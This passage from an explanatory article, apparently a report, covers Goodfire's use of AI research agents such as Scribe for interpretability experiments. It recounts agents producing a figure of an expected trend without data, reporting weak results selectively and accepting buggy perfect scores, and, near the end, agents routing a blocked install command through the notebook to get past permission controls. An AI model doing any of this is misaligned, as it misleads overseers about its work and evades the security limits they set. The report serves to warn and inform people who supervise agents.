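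The technical paper will need to describe how the AI tools reached their judgements, because Cammarata's optimism depends partly on such tools. In a post quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, he says that interpretability will be solved in time "as automated scientists keep improving". AI systems would have to do almost all the work of labelling millions of neurons, and a person's close study of 500 neurons does not show that these systems can do it to the same standard.

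### Goodfire's experience with research agents

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* also describes how the company's own staff use AI agents for interpretability experiments. It covers selected successes and typical failures but does not report how many experiments the agents ran or how often they went wrong. Its examples involve GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models from 2025, so current agents may do better.

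The company's agent, Scribe, works in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes and lets a researcher run one piece of code at a time. Scribe can therefore load a large model once and keep using it. An agent that writes ordinary scripts has to reload everything after each small mistake and tends to leave behind a confusing collection of nearly identical files.

In an early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and some example code. Scribe's only instruction was to find interesting features related to known biology. It found several, including one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery with which cells make proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their paper on Evo 2. The rediscovery shows that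 the agent can find a feature that experts consider worth reporting, but the model behind the agent may have read about it.

In other experiments, Scribe looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, and found a way to reduce unwanted memorisation in a vision model by removing weights. It also steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations for smiling and frowning faces. Goodfire supplied the idea for this last experiment from an existing paper, so the agent only carried it out.

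Goodfire sees two main advantages in using agents. The first is that several can work on the same open question at once, often by different routes, and only one needs to find something useful for the effort to be worthwhile. The second is that they have some knowledge of almost every subject. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently when it encounters the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist working with an agent might see nothing special about these sequences, but the agent, like a biologist, would immediately recognise them as the three signals that tell a cell to stop building a protein.

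The agents' mistakes mostly made their results look better than they were. Goodfire describes three habits:

- Shortcutting. An agent that could not download a dataset produced a figure showing the trend it would have expected to find.
- Selective reporting. Agents called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal", or highlighted the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
- Mistaking errors for breakthroughs. An agent with a bug in its code might get 100% accuracy and accept the result without question.

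Goodfire expects many of these habits to disappear as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 was still overconfident when it worked for Chanin, and mistook a bug for a negative result. Goodfire thinks research is difficult for agents because it has no equivalent of the tests that show whether software works. An agent has to judge when to give up on an idea and when a result is too good to be true, which researchers learn mainly from experience.

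Goodfire has tried using other AI systems as critics. Some review a finished experiment, while others watch the agent for shortcuts as it works and can intervene. GPT-5, for instance, found an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4 after reading the record of its work. But Goodfire does not report how many errors the critics catch or how often they object to sound work.

People still decide what to investigate, supply the background and check the results. Much of what an agent needs to know, including which ideas have already failed, is in chat threads or researchers' memories. Goodfire says that human checking has become the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run, as Tan also found.

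Agents need supervision while they work as well as afterwards. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked by a permission setting, and then realise they could issue the same command through the notebook. Because the notebook let them bypass the security controls, the company warns others to add their own checks or run agents in an isolated environment.

Goodfire considers a backlog of unchecked experiments less serious than a backlog of unchecked software. Agent-written code that nobody understands is hard to change later, whereas an unread experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question. This holds as long as nobody builds on the experiment. But Goodfire also recommends having agents propose follow-up experiments after an initial success and running them in parallel. If a bug produced the initial success, every follow-up starts from the same mistake, and a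 person who checks only the latest results may not find it.
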